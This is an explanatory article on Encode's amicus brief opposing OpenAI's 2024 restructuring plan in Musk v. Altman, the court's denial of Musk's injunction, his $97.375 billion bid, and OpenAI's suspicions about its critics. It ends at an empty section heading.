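# The dispute between Encode and OpenAI over OpenAI's restructuring and its subpoenas to critics

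## OpenAI, Encode and Musk's lawsuit before December 2024

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a charity. At the end of 2024 it published a plan to move its business into a for-profit corporation that the charity would no longer control. Encode, a small youth-led nonprofit in the United States that campaigns for AI safety laws, filed a brief in Elon Musk's existing lawsuit against OpenAI, asking the federal court to block the plan. In 2025 OpenAI used that lawsuit to demand documents from Encode, Encode's general counsel and at least six other nonprofits that had criticised the company. Encode accused OpenAI of intimidation. OpenAI answered that it had good reason to ask whether commercial rivals were backing its critics.

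The lawsuit is Musk v. Altman, named after Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, though the press often calls it Musk v. OpenAI. In May 2025 OpenAI gave up on ending the charity's control, as O'Brien and Beaty reported in *OpenAI's CEO just ditched a months-long effort to abandon non-profit control* (2025). OpenAI completed a revised restructuring that October. In May 2026 a jury found that Musk had sued too late and the judge dismissed his claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

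### From charity to capped-profit company

OpenAI (2015) said in its founding announcement that its goal was to advance AI for the benefit of humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Altman and Musk were its co-chairs, and they and other backers committed $1 billion. OpenAI later said it had raised only $137 million in cash donations, plus computing credits and discounts from cloud providers.

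A charity has no owners, so investors seeking a return cannot buy a share of it, and its directors must use its assets for its stated purpose. That suited OpenAI as a research lab with no products, but it became a handicap once OpenAI's leaders concluded that progress depended on very large amounts of computing power. Competitors often belonged to companies with their own cloud businesses, so, as Fortune (2019) pointed out, they did not have to pay the market price for server time.

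In March 2019, OpenAI created a new company under the charity, which OpenAI (2019) called a "capped-profit" company. Investors and employees could hold stakes in it and earn a return up to a ceiling. For the first round of investors, the ceiling was 100 times the investment, so someone who put in $10 million could take out at most $1 billion. Anything above the ceiling belonged to the charity, whose board also ran the company. Investors agreed in writing that the mission came first, even if they lost their whole stake. Only board members without a stake could vote on matters where the mission and the investors' interests might conflict.

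So the charity had both a claim on any enormous profits and the power to appoint the board and direct the business. People in this dispute call that power "nonprofit control", and most of the argument is about it.

That power had limits in practice. In November 2023 the charity's board used it to dismiss Altman. He returned within days, and the directors Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, who had taken part in the decision, lost their seats. One can read the episode as proof that nonprofit control was already weak, or as a reason to strengthen it. It also showed OpenAI's investors that a board with no duty to protect their money could abruptly remove the chief executive.

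### The plan of December 2024

In September 2024, news broke that Altman meant to take control away from the nonprofit board, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. OpenAI published its own account of the plan on 26 December, according to Encode's brief, although the page is now dated 27 December.

OpenAI (2024) said it wanted to restructure to raise more capital. In 2019 it had expected to need about $10 billion to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as a highly autonomous system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. By 2024, it wrote, large companies were investing hundreds of billions of dollars in AI. It said investors were willing to back it, but at this scale they wanted "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". Investors also seem to have had some leverage. Obsolete's *Four Predictions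 About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control* recounts that in two funding rounds, OpenAI reportedly gave investors the right to claw back tens of billions of dollars if it did not end nonprofit control by certain deadlines.

OpenAI proposed to turn the capped-profit company into a Delaware public benefit corporation (PBC) with ordinary shares. The charity would receive some of those shares, at a value set by independent financial advisers. OpenAI predicted that the charity would become one of the best-resourced nonprofits in history, with its own staff and charitable projects in fields such as health care, education and science. The contentious part of the proposal was that the PBC would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business".

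A PBC is a for-profit company whose founding document names a public benefit, which in OpenAI's case would be its mission. The directors must balance that benefit against shareholders' financial interests and the interests of other people the company affects. Anthropic, a rival AI developer, uses this form, and so does Musk's own AI company, as ITPro's *OpenAI is shifting to a for-profit corporate structure* noted.

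A PBC's directors must weigh its purpose alongside other interests but, unlike a charity's directors, don't have to put it first. The board itself decides how to weigh those interests, as The Fletcher School at Tufts University explains. Under the section of Delaware law that Encode quoted to the court, the public benefit provisions also don't give directors a duty to any member of the public who stands to gain from the stated benefit.

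This difference explains why a promise of more money for the charity did not satisfy the critics. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and AI pioneer, objected that OpenAI had taken tax and other benefits as a nonprofit and now wanted to "tear all of that up when it becomes inconvenient", according to Gizmodo's *Godfather of AI Throws Support Behind Elon Musk's Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, from a coalition that Encode helped to lead, cites Altman's 2017 explanation that OpenAI was a nonprofit because "we don't ever want to be making decisions to benefit shareholders". Lawfare reported that AI experts and legal scholars warned that, under a later version of the plan, the key decision-makers would no longer owe their first legal duty to the charitable mission.

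OpenAI could reasonably have replied that a charity's control over a lab matters little if the lab cannot raise enough money to stay near the front. That argument supports making fundraising easier, but it supports removing nonprofit control only if investors would have refused to invest while that control remained. The public could not see the negotiations that would show whether they would have refused.

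### Encode

Sneha Revanur, a 15-year-old high school student in California, founded Encode, then called Encode Justice, in July 2020 to oppose Proposition 25. The state ballot measure would have replaced cash bail with software that scored defendants for risk. She and 15 other teenage volunteers held town halls, wrote opinion pieces, and phoned and texted voters, according to a CNN story carried by KTVZ. Voters rejected the measure that November, though it is impossible to tell how much the group influenced the result. Encode continued after the campaign and widened its focus to AI in general.

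Encode's reported membership grew. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Interview with Sneha Revanur, "the Greta Thunberg of AI"* (2024) put it at 900 young people in 30 countries. That December, in its *Motion for Leave to File Amicus Curiae Brief* (2024), Encode described itself to the court as a network of over 1,000 volunteers in 40 countries. Because these are volunteers, their number is a poor measure of the group's capacity to fight a legal battle. Goldman (2025), in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law*, counted three full-time employees in October 2025. Revanur was not among them because she was still at college.

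"Youth-led" accurately describes Encode's founder and president, and the volunteers whose generation it claimed to represent in court, but it does not mean that teenagers wrote the legal arguments or negotiated the bills. The professional staff were young adults with ordinary policy careers. Nathan Calvin, the general counsel, was 29 in October 2025. He has degrees in law and public policy from Stanford, and had worked for the Senate Judiciary Committee and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group concerned with catastrophic AI risks, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Nathan Calvin*. He joined Encode in 2024, two years after law school, according to a San Francisco Standard passage quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI #15*. Encode has since dropped the emphasis on youth. On its website in 2026, it calls itself "a small advocacy team" and lists ten people.

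Encode, a small organisation, had already challenged the AI industry once, in 2024, when it co-sponsored SB 1047. This California bill would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. In California, a bill's sponsor can be an outside organisation that helps shape it and lobbies for it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 that September. Encode then sponsored a successor, SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later. OpenAI demanded Encode's documents during the final weeks of work on that law.

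### Musk's case

Musk was the largest early donor to OpenAI, but accounts of how much he gave differ. In their *Verified First Amended Complaint* (2024), Musk and Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director who joined the suit as a plaintiff, put the total at more than $44 million in cash by September 2020. Coverage of the trial usually gave $38 million, a figure that Axios' *Elon gets his day in trial against OpenAI* (2026) attributes to OpenAI. OpenAI said in December 2024 that less than a third of its $137 million came from Musk, which means less than about $45.7 million and is consistent with both figures.

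Both sides agree that OpenAI's founders discussed a for-profit company in 2017 and that the talks went badly, but they disagree about what each founder wanted. According to Musk, Altman and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, pressed him to accept a conversion. He replied in an email that September that they should either leave and start something of their own or "continue with OpenAI as a non-profit", and that he would pay nothing more until they committed themselves. They reassured him, and he gave at least another $10 million. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, told the jury that Musk himself wanted a for-profit and more than half of its ownership, tried to merge OpenAI with his car company Tesla, and cut off his quarterly donations of $5 million in the middle of the talks. In the complaint, Musk and Zilis admit that he "briefly toyed" with using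 Tesla as OpenAI's "cash cow".

Musk left the board in February 2018. OpenAI said at the time that Tesla's growing work on AI gave him a conflict of interest. In 2023 he launched xAI, a direct competitor to OpenAI, as a Nevada public benefit corporation.

Musk first sued in early 2024, according to SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk tries to block OpenAI's for-profit transition in latest legal tussle* (2024). He dropped that case, which was in a California state court, and sued again in federal court in August, according to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al*. By November the complaint ran to 107 pages and 26 claims, with xAI as a plaintiff and Microsoft, OpenAI's largest corporate partner, among the defendants. The central accusation was that Altman and Brockman had obtained Musk's money by promising a permanent nonprofit, then used the charity's staff and technology to build a business for private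 gain. Lawyers call this breach of charitable trust, which means using charitable gifts for a purpose other than the one they were given for. Musk and Zilis also alleged fraud, racketeering and anticompetitive conduct. By the time of the trial, only the claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment were left, Fortune (2026) reported. Unjust enrichment means keeping a benefit that in fairness belongs to someone else.

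Musk's case was difficult from the start because American law makes it hard for donors to recover or redirect a gift through the courts, as Fortune (2024) observed before the federal suit had got far. The timing also weakened his case. According to his own complaint, Altman emailed him a draft of the capped-profit announcement in March 2019, and he responded only by asking OpenAI to make clear that he had no financial interest in the new company. Zilis was on the charity's board when the company launched. OpenAI argued that Musk had no standing to sue and wanted to hobble a competitor of xAI.

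On 29 November 2024 Musk asked for a preliminary injunction, a court order that stops someone from doing something until the case is decided. In their *Plaintiffs' Notice of Motion and Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2024), Musk and Zilis wanted the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, to forbid four things:

- agreements under which OpenAI's investors would not fund its competitors;
- overlapping board seats between OpenAI and Microsoft, and any use of sensitive information that had passed through them;
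- the conversion of the charity into a for-profit enterprise, or the transfer of its important assets;
- business between OpenAI and companies in which any of the defendants had a material financial interest.

Two of these four would plainly have helped xAI, whatever they did for the charity. Encode backed only the request to stop the conversion.

To get such an order, a plaintiff normally has to show that he will probably win the case, that he will otherwise suffer harm no later judgment can repair, that the balance of hardship favours him, and that the order is in the public interest. Musk and OpenAI could argue about the first three from their own emails and contracts, but an outsider might have something to add about the public interest.

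### Friends of the court and other outsiders

An amicus brief (from the Latin *amicus curiae*, "friend of the court") is a written argument from someone who is neither suing nor being sued in the case. The judge decides whether to accept it and does not have to give it any particular weight. Filing one does not make the filer a party to the case or give them the right to call witnesses or appeal. Encode was in this position, known legally as a non-party, from December 2024 onwards.

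Discovery is the stage of a lawsuit at which each side can make the other hand over evidence, such as emails, contracts and sworn answers to questions. American discovery is broad, and a party can also send a subpoena, a legal demand for documents or testimony, to people or organizations outside the lawsuit that may hold something relevant. OpenAI used its subpoenas to demand documents from its critics. A party's lawyers can issue a subpoena in the court's name without first asking the judge whether it is reasonable. A judge usually looks at it only if the recipient objects and one side or the other takes the dispute to court.

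## Encode's brief against the restructuring and the court's ruling, December 2024 to March 2025

Encode filed its brief on 27 December 2024, one day after OpenAI published its plan. The seven-page argument supports only the part of Musk's motion that would have stopped the restructuring.

Musk's side consented to the filing, but OpenAI, Microsoft and two individual defendants did not. The two were Reid Hoffman, a Microsoft director who had also sat on OpenAI's board, and Deannah Templeton, a Microsoft employee who had been a non-voting observer on that board. Microsoft also filed an opposition to Encode, according to Law360's list of case documents. Judge Gonzalez Rogers allowed the amicus brief despite the objections, according to *A different take on the Musk v OpenAI preliminary injunction*, a pseudonymous post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

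Encode declared that no party's lawyer had written any part of the brief, and that only Encode and its counsel had contributed money to prepare or submit it. If true, this rules out the simplest kind of coordination, in which Musk paid for the brief. The declaration does not cover Encode's general funding, which OpenAI later asked about.

### AI safety as a public interest

Encode addressed only the public-interest part of the injunction test. It relied on *Stormans v. Selecky* (2009), in which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that the public interest becomes relevant when an injunction could affect people outside the case.

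Encode argued that the safety of advanced AI affects everyone. Altman had signed a public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Encode added that a judge did not have to believe in that risk, because the public already faced biased algorithms, disinformation and lost jobs. It also cited two polls. In a Pew survey from late 2023, 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, and 10% were more excited than concerned. In the other poll, 86% of voters believed that AI could accidentally cause a catastrophe.

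The polls only weakly support Encode's argument. Encode quoted no question about who should control an AI company, and the second poll came from the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, which also campaigns on AI policy. Hardly anyone disputes that the public wants AI to be safe. Encode needed to show that nonprofit control would make OpenAI safer, but it offered no evidence about how OpenAI had behaved under that control.

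Encode could cite OpenAI's own filings. OpenAI had told the US tax authority that its mission was to build AI that "safely benefits humanity" without being constrained by a need for financial return. When it registered as a charity in California in 2017, it wrote that it wanted to help the world build safe AI. These statements made it hard for OpenAI to argue that its structure had nothing to do with safety.

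### What the directors would owe the public

Most of Encode's legal authorities concern directors' duties. In *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), the Delaware Supreme Court held that the people who control a charity with a limited purpose "have a special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets". A lower Delaware court later read *Oberly* to mean that a charity's board owes duties to the charity's beneficiaries. OpenAI had named its beneficiaries in its charter, a statement of principles on its website, where it wrote that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity".

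Encode contrasted this with section 365 of Delaware's corporation law, under which a PBC's directors must balance competing interests and the public benefit creates no duty to the people who would gain from it. It concluded that the restructuring would replace an organisation "bound by law to ensure the safety of advanced AI" with one bound only to balance those interests, and that the duty to humanity would "evaporate".

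Encode drew a real contrast but overstated the charity's side of it. The purpose clause in OpenAI's founding certificates, which the judge later quoted, commits the charity to funding the research, development and distribution of AI technology that will benefit the public, and says OpenAI will seek to make the technology open source "when applicable". A board could advance that purpose with much caution or very little.

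Members of the public generally cannot sue a charity's directors to enforce their duties, even if the charity exists for the public's benefit. The state attorney general does that for them. The public therefore had little direct power to lose in the restructuring, but it stood to lose indirect power. Under the existing structure, an attorney general could insist that the people running the AI business put the charitable mission first. After the restructuring, the attorney general could still supervise the charity, but the charity would no longer run the business.

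Encode gave two examples of safeguards that would disappear. One was OpenAI's promise in its charter to "stop competing with and start assisting" a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. Encode asked how a company that had to seek a return for its investors could legally help a competitor this way.

Probably no one could have enforced this promise against the nonprofit either. The board would decide whether a rival was value-aligned and close to AGI, and the charter is a public statement of policy, not a contract with a particular person. An attorney general might cite the charter as evidence of how OpenAI understood its mission, but would probably not persuade a court to order OpenAI to stop competing. The nonprofit structure mainly allowed directors to keep the promise without wronging any shareholder, because no shareholder's interests ranked alongside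 the mission. A PBC's directors might be able to keep it too, since they may give weight to the public benefit, but they would have to justify the cost to investors.

The other safeguard was a legal power rather than a promise, so losing it would have been a definite loss. In a text message of October 2022, Altman wrote that the capped-profit structure "also lets the board cancel all equity if needed for safety". OpenAI had published the message itself two weeks before Encode's filing, in a post meant to show that Musk had wanted a for-profit. Encode said that the charity's board obviously could not cancel all equity after the restructuring, but cited no authority. Encode was probably right, because a shareholder in an ordinary corporation cannot cancel everyone else's shares.

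The board may never have used this power, because cancelling all equity would have cost OpenAI's investors and employees a fortune. In 2023 the board had also failed to make its dismissal of Altman last a week. Still, the power could affect negotiations even if nobody expected the board to use it, and investors who had accepted it in 2019 evidently wanted more conventional terms by 2024.

### Whether control over AGI has a price

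OpenAI had proposed to compensate the charity with shares. Encode replied that the charity's control over the company was itself a charitable asset, and that OpenAI's own statements implied no valuation of it could be high enough. The company had advised investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation", because it was hard to know what role money would play after AGI. Altman had said that AGI would "get built exactly once". Encode asked what a buyer could pay, if that was true, for the right to decide how it happened.

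Taken literally, Encode's argument is too broad. If no sum could ever be enough, the charity could not give up control even to save the company from bankruptcy, or in exchange for enough money to fund more safety research than OpenAI would ever do. The value of control also depends on how the company is doing. Control of a lab that has fallen far behind would not let the charity decide how anyone builds AGI. Encode also set no limit on the price because it accepted OpenAI's predictions. Those predictions helped OpenAI raise money, so a court would want a better reason to treat them as fact.

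A more modest claim is easier to defend, which is that control may well have a price but the charity could not use the money to buy anything equivalent. In *What the Headlines Miss About the Latest Decision*, the journalist Garrison Lovely quoted Michael Dorff, who directs a business law institute at UCLA. Dorff explained that a charity is supposed to change its purpose only when the old one is defunct. The March of Dimes, founded to fight polio, could move on to other work once vaccination had nearly eliminated the disease. OpenAI's purpose of developing safe AI for everyone's benefit was not defunct, and control over a leading AI company suited that purpose in a way that money did not. OpenAI would presumably have answered that its purpose was staying the same and that a rich foundation with a large shareholding was a better way to pursue it.

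Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, who had the clearest authority over the charity, filed her own amicus brief in December. She took no position on the injunction, but told the court that she was reviewing OpenAI's plan and would act if it harmed the charity. *A different take* quotes much of her brief. Like Encode, she cited *Oberly*, though she used it for the principle that directors exceed their powers if they do something that clearly threatens a charity's goals. But she also said she might examine whether the deal was "entirely fair", under a strict Delaware test that looks at both the price and how the parties arrived at it. That test would be unnecessary if no price could be fair, so she left open the possibility that Encode wanted to exclude, that some price could be.

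On 10 February 2025, Musk and a group of investors offered $97.375 billion for all of OpenAI's assets. OpenAI rejected the offer and showed it to the judge, arguing that Musk apparently opposed any transfer of the charity's assets except one to himself. The offer was also awkward for Encode, which had backed Musk's request to stop such transfers. But it may have helped the charity. Meyer (2025), in *Why Elon Musk may yet prevail*, pointed out that if the charity received less in a restructuring than Musk had offered, the attorneys general could use the difference as an argument against the deal.

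### OpenAI's answer and support from two AI scientists

OpenAI had already responded to Musk's motion in mid-December. The Decoder reported that OpenAI accused him of pursuing his own interests and those of xAI. OpenAI said the nonprofit would remain, be strengthened by the changes, and own a significant part of the new PBC. The Star's *OpenAI fires back at Elon Musk bid to block for-profit conversion* (2024) described the planned holding as a minority stake.

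This was a good answer to anyone who thought the charity would disappear or end up poor, but Encode expected it to survive and lose control. A minority shareholder cannot stop the release of a dangerous product, however valuable its shares are. OpenAI's argument about capital was better, and Encode's brief did not explain how OpenAI could raise the money it said it needed while the charity stayed in charge. Encode may have thought this was OpenAI's problem, but a judge weighing the public interest could reasonably have wanted an explanation.

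Two days after the filing, Encode (2024) issued a press release with statements from Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. Hinton's complaint that OpenAI was tearing up its promises came from this release, and he added that allowing it to do so would send "a very bad message to other actors in the ecosystem". Russell said the nonprofit board was giving up "its own reason for existing", because it could no longer prevent OpenAI from exposing humanity to existential risk.

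Their support brought Encode far more attention than a small group's court filing would normally get, and it lent authority to the brief's premise that advanced AI could be dangerous. They had no special expertise in the disputed legal points, and they supported the brief publicly without signing it.

### The hearing and the injunction test

Gonzalez Rogers was due to hear the motion on 14 January 2025 but heard it on 4 February. She called it a "stretch" to claim irreparable harm to Musk, described the case as "billionaires vs. billionaires", and asked why he had put in tens of millions of dollars without a written contract, Fortune (2025) reported. His lawyer, Marc Toberoff, replied that Musk's relationship with Altman had been "built on trust". But she also said it was plausible that Musk was telling the truth, and that the jury would find out when he testified, according to Fortune (2025).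 Law360's *OpenAI Judge Rips Musk's 'Broad' Bid To Block For-Profit* (2025) quotes her as promising that "something is going to trial in this case".

She set out the legal test in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025), dated 4 March. Under the Supreme Court's 2008 decision in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council*, Musk had to show that he would probably succeed on his claims, that he faced irreparable harm without an injunction, that the balance of hardship (the order's "balance of equities") favored him, and that an injunction was in the public interest.

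The Ninth Circuit applies a "sliding scale", so a strong showing on one point can make up for a weaker one on another. A plaintiff who raises "serious questions" about the merits, without showing that he will probably win, can still get an injunction, but only if the balance of hardships tips sharply in his favour. He must also show that irreparable harm is likely and that the injunction is in the public interest. Encode's argument about the public interest could therefore have mattered in principle, but it could not have been enough alone, because the plaintiff would still have had to raise serious questions about the merits.

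### What the judge denied

The judge denied all four of Musk's requests. Three of them failed without much difficulty.

Musk and xAI had accused OpenAI and Microsoft of violating antitrust law by forbidding investors to fund competitors. They relied mainly on three newspaper articles as proof and produced no sworn statement from an investor. Altman swore that OpenAI had only told certain investors that they would lose access to its confidential information if they made non-passive investments in a competitor. The judge also noted that xAI had raised more than $11 billion, which made its claim of irreparable harm hard to believe.

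The request about overlapping boards came too late, because Hoffman had left OpenAI's board in March 2023 and Templeton had given up her observer's seat in July 2024, months before Musk added the claim to his suit. California law allows only certain people, such as a charity's current directors, officers and members, to sue over self-dealing, meaning deals in which the charity's directors have a personal financial stake. Musk and Zilis were none of these. The attorney general could have authorised them to sue but had not answered their request.

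The request to stop the conversion, which Encode supported, was much closer. Musk had to show that his donations, which the judge put at an undisputed $44 million or more, had created a charitable trust or an enforceable contract. He had no written agreement, so he relied on emails. In one from 2015, Altman proposed a nonprofit and Musk replied "Agree on all". In another, Altman answered Musk's ultimatum of September 2017 by saying he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. The judge found the emails "highly suggestive" and rejected OpenAI's contention that there was no evidence of such a commitment. But there was also evidence that Musk himself had considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit. She called his chances of winning "a toss-up", which was not enough to grant the request.

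The judge did not explain why the looser version of the test did not help Musk, even though a toss-up sounds like a serious question. Her reason seems to be that she treated the other three factors as "derivative of, and dependent on" the existence of a trust. Until she knew whether there was one, she could not say that the hardships tipped sharply towards Musk.

### What she wrote about the public interest

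The judge was much more favourable to Musk when she assumed that a trust existed. In that case, she reasoned, preventing a breach of it would be in the public interest. OpenAI's certificates of incorporation described it as "not organized for the private gain of any person", and she accepted that the public would benefit from an injunction if a transfer to a for-profit structure put its charitable purposes at risk. The balance of equities would also "certainly tip towards plaintiffs", because Altman and Brockman had promised not to use OpenAI to enrich themselves.

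She went furthest on irreparable harm, agreeing that "significant and irreparable harm is incurred when the public's money is used" to turn a nonprofit into a for-profit. By public money she meant the tax deductions that donors receive. The *Different take* post found this puzzling, since irreparable harm normally means harm that money cannot put right, and a lost tax deduction is a sum of money. A completed conversion would be difficult to undo, however. She was also describing harm to the public, although the test asks about harm to the plaintiff. She had found it a stretch to say that Musk himself would be irreparably harmed, and added in a footnote that his $97 billion offer undermined that claim.

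The judge then proposed a trial in autumn 2025 on the charitable-trust claim, and perhaps the related contract claims, if the rest of the case waited. Otherwise, she did not expect the whole case to be ready before 2027 or 2028. The trial date later moved to 27 April 2026, as OpenAI (2026) noted in a filing that month.

Both sides could welcome parts of the ruling. Toberoff welcomed the early trial. Dorff called the ruling "a big win for Musk", because a pending trial would make it harder for OpenAI to move quickly. OpenAI had little time because the clawback deadline for its $6.6 billion funding round, Lovely reported, fell in October 2026. Dorff added that directors who breached their duties by going ahead out of self-interest could be personally liable for the charity's losses. NBC Bay Area's *Musk loses injunction bid in OpenAI lawsuit but still wins big* (2025) quoted Joseph Grundfest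 of Stanford, who took the judge to mean that there "might well be a charitable trust" but that she needed more evidence.

Geeta Kohli Tewari, a professor at Delaware Law School, was less impressed. She told Meyer that a donor without a binding contract cannot stop a nonprofit from converting, just as a parent cannot choose a grown child's career.

In a footnote to the order, the judge found that Musk's standing, the legal right to bring the claim, was sufficient for this motion, but he lacked proof that a trust existed. Lovely therefore went further than the order allows when he wrote that the judge would essentially have granted the injunction if Musk had clearly had standing. A former OpenAI employee told Lovely that, with standing, Musk's chances of winning would be "definitely over 75%". The *Different take* post pointed out the judge's finding on standing. Its author has no legal training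 and Lovely had consulted people who do, but the footnote settles this point.

The attorneys general would not have needed Musk's emails, since OpenAI's assets were tied to its charitable purpose regardless of who had donated them. But in her ruling, the judge did not decide that the restructuring would violate that purpose, only that a violation would be serious.

### Whether Encode's brief influenced the ruling

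There is no sign that the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California relied on Encode's brief. In her order, the judge never mentions Encode or cites *Oberly* or section 365, and she does not discuss the promise to assist a competitor or the power to cancel equity. She cites only one of the brief's authorities, *Alliance for the Wild Rockies v. Cottrell*, a standard reference for the injunction test.

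The judge reached a conclusion Encode wanted, that the public has an interest in holding a charity to its purpose, but for different reasons. Encode had argued from the dangers of AI, while her reasons concerned charitable promises and tax deductions and would apply equally to a charitable hospital or museum. She relied on an exhibit to Musk's complaint for OpenAI's purpose.

The judge did not discuss Encode's brief in her order, but she may still have considered it. She also did not discuss the brief from Delaware's attorney general, which carried far more official weight. At most, one can say that she accepted Encode's brief and that nothing in her ruling contradicts its main point about the public interest. The brief probably had more effect outside the courtroom, because it gave journalists and other campaigners a short statement of the case against the restructuring that did not come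 from Musk.

### The former employees' brief

In April 2025, Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig also filed a brief, on behalf of twelve former OpenAI employees (Goldman, 2025, *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit*). Most of them had worked on AI safety or policy, and they accused OpenAI of abandoning the mission that had drawn them to the company.

One of them, Todor Markov, submitted a three-page declaration calling Altman "a person of low integrity" who had lied to employees about his part in making departing staff sign lifetime non-disparagement agreements. Markov said he had come to see the charter as a "smoke screen" for attracting idealistic employees. He worked at Anthropic, a competitor, at the time, which is a reason for some caution, but much of his savings was in OpenAI equity and he stood to lose money if Musk won. OpenAI replied that its nonprofit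 "isn't going anywhere" and that it was adopting the same form as Anthropic and xAI. That comparison did not answer the objection, because neither company had begun as a charity and then asked to be released from the charity's control.

Gonzalez Rogers refused to accept the brief. In a footnote to her order of 1 May 2025 on OpenAI's motions to dismiss, she explained that the brief contained factual assertions and did not help her understand the legal issues.

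People who followed the case online offered several explanations for why the court accepted Encode's brief but not the employees'. One, that courts more readily accept a brief when the parties consent to it, cannot explain the difference because OpenAI and Microsoft had refused to consent to Encode's. Another is that the employees were giving evidence about meetings and promises they had witnessed, while Encode argued mostly from public documents. Musk could have called the employees as witnesses, which would have allowed OpenAI's lawyers to cross-examine them. This explanation has some merit, though Encode's brief also contained factual claims, including the opinion polls.

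Timing probably mattered more. Encode filed while the judge was considering an injunction, which required her to look at evidence and weigh the public interest. By April she was considering motions to dismiss. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether they amount to a legal claim, so the employees' recollections could not have changed her decision.

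In the same order, she dismissed the claims Musk had brought on the charity's behalf, ruling that he lacked standing. He could continue suing over his own donations. The attorneys general of Delaware and California were now largely responsible for protecting the charity.

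## Why OpenAI suspected that Musk was behind its critics

Besides suing to stop the restructuring, Musk tried to buy the charity's assets in February 2025 and asked the head of another competitor to join him. In the same months, foundations, labour groups, former employees and small campaign groups pressed the attorneys general to intervene, often with arguments like his. OpenAI had good evidence about Musk's own conduct and came to suspect that he was behind some of these critics, but it had very little evidence about what they had done.

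### Musk's bid and OpenAI's counterclaims

Musk's lawyer, Toberoff, sent OpenAI's board the $97.375 billion offer on 10 February 2025, six days after the injunction hearing. The bidders were xAI and investors including Baron Capital, Valor Management and Atreides Management. The board unanimously rejected the offer four days later.

In counterclaims filed on 9 April, OpenAI (2025) called the offer a "sham bid" and accused Musk and xAI of unfair competition and of interfering with its relationships with investors, employees and customers. It asked for damages and an order forbidding further interference.

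OpenAI doubted for several reasons that Musk meant to buy anything. Toberoff gave the letter to the Wall Street Journal before it reached the board. The letter contained no proof that the bidders could raise $97.4 billion, and OpenAI said none of them had examined its business. OpenAI also said the price was a joking reference to 974 Praf, a character in Iain Banks's *Look to Windward*, which is part of what OpenAI called Musk's favourite science fiction series. Ron Baron, one of the backers, admitted on CNBC that he had committed $5 million, about 0.005% of the price. According to OpenAI, he also suggested that the bid was meant to obtain "discovery" and get "behind the wall" at OpenAI.

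Baron's remark is the strongest of this evidence because it came from one of the bidders, although OpenAI was paraphrasing an ally of its opponent. The joke proves little, since a buyer can choose a number as a joke and still intend to pay it. Musk may also have wanted both to own OpenAI if the board accepted and to make the restructuring harder if it refused.

OpenAI also complained that Musk was artificially raising the minimum value that anyone could put on the charity's interests. The complaint is odd because the charity was one of the three OpenAI entities that brought the counterclaims, and a higher valuation should have helped it. The investors and employees who would own the rest of the company had the most to lose from a higher price.

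The bid was part of what OpenAI described as a long campaign. The counterclaims also cover Musk's attacks on OpenAI to his more than 200 million followers on X, a demand for OpenAI's confidential records, the lawsuit he dropped in 2024, and letters urging the attorneys general to force an auction of the charity's assets. They also cite his support in March 2023 for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI models. He had quietly incorporated xAI days earlier, and OpenAI argued that a pause would have let his new company catch up.

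The counterclaims do not name any of the nonprofits that OpenAI later subpoenaed. But the call for a pause came from one of them, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against large-scale risks from AI. OpenAI was therefore already treating a nonprofit's campaign as useful to Musk, whatever the nonprofit's reasons for running it.

In August 2025 the judge allowed the counterclaims to go ahead (Rogelberg, 2025, *Elon Musk tried to court Mark Zuckerberg*). From then on, OpenAI had a legitimate legal reason to find out who had joined the bid, whom Musk had asked, and what he had told them.

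### Meta and Zuckerberg

OpenAI's theory also included Meta, the owner of Facebook and a competitor in AI, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. In December 2024, Meta had written to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, asking him to stop the restructuring. According to SiliconANGLE's *Meta Platforms joins forces with Elon Musk* (2024), Meta warned that approving it would "set a dangerous precedent" because startups could enjoy the advantages of being a nonprofit until they became profitable.

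Zuckerberg told Musk about this letter in a text message on 13 December 2024 and described it as support for Musk's lawsuit. The message became an exhibit at the 2026 trial. It revealed little that was secret, since the Wall Street Journal reported on the letter the same day, but it shows that the two men were in friendly contact about the case.

Musk and Zuckerberg also discussed the bid. On 3 February 2025 Zuckerberg texted Musk to praise his work for the Trump administration and offer further help. Musk replied by asking whether Zuckerberg was "open to the idea of bidding on the OpenAI IP [intellectual property]" with him and others, according to court records described in *2 years after Musk challenged Zuckerberg to a cage match* (Rogelberg, 2026). Zuckerberg offered to talk about it "live", and Musk said he would call the next day. The bid arrived a week later, but neither Zuckerberg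 nor Meta had signed the letter of intent.

OpenAI had learned of the approach by August 2025 and demanded Meta's correspondence. Meta objected that, since it had not joined the bid, its documents "can hold no evidence of 'coordination' with Musk". That claim was too strong, because a company can discuss a bid or help plan one without putting money into it, and the texts were at least relevant to whether Meta had coordinated with Musk. Musk's lawyers later dismissed his exchanges with Zuckerberg as "tangential and prejudicial".

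OpenAI was right to suspect that Musk had sought help from one of its largest competitors. But Meta did not join the bid, which weakens the idea of a joint plan, and it had its own commercial reasons for wanting to slow OpenAI down. Musk's contact with Mark Zuckerberg, who also controlled an AI company, was not evidence that Musk was behind the foundations and campaign groups that criticized OpenAI.

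### The campaigns against the restructuring

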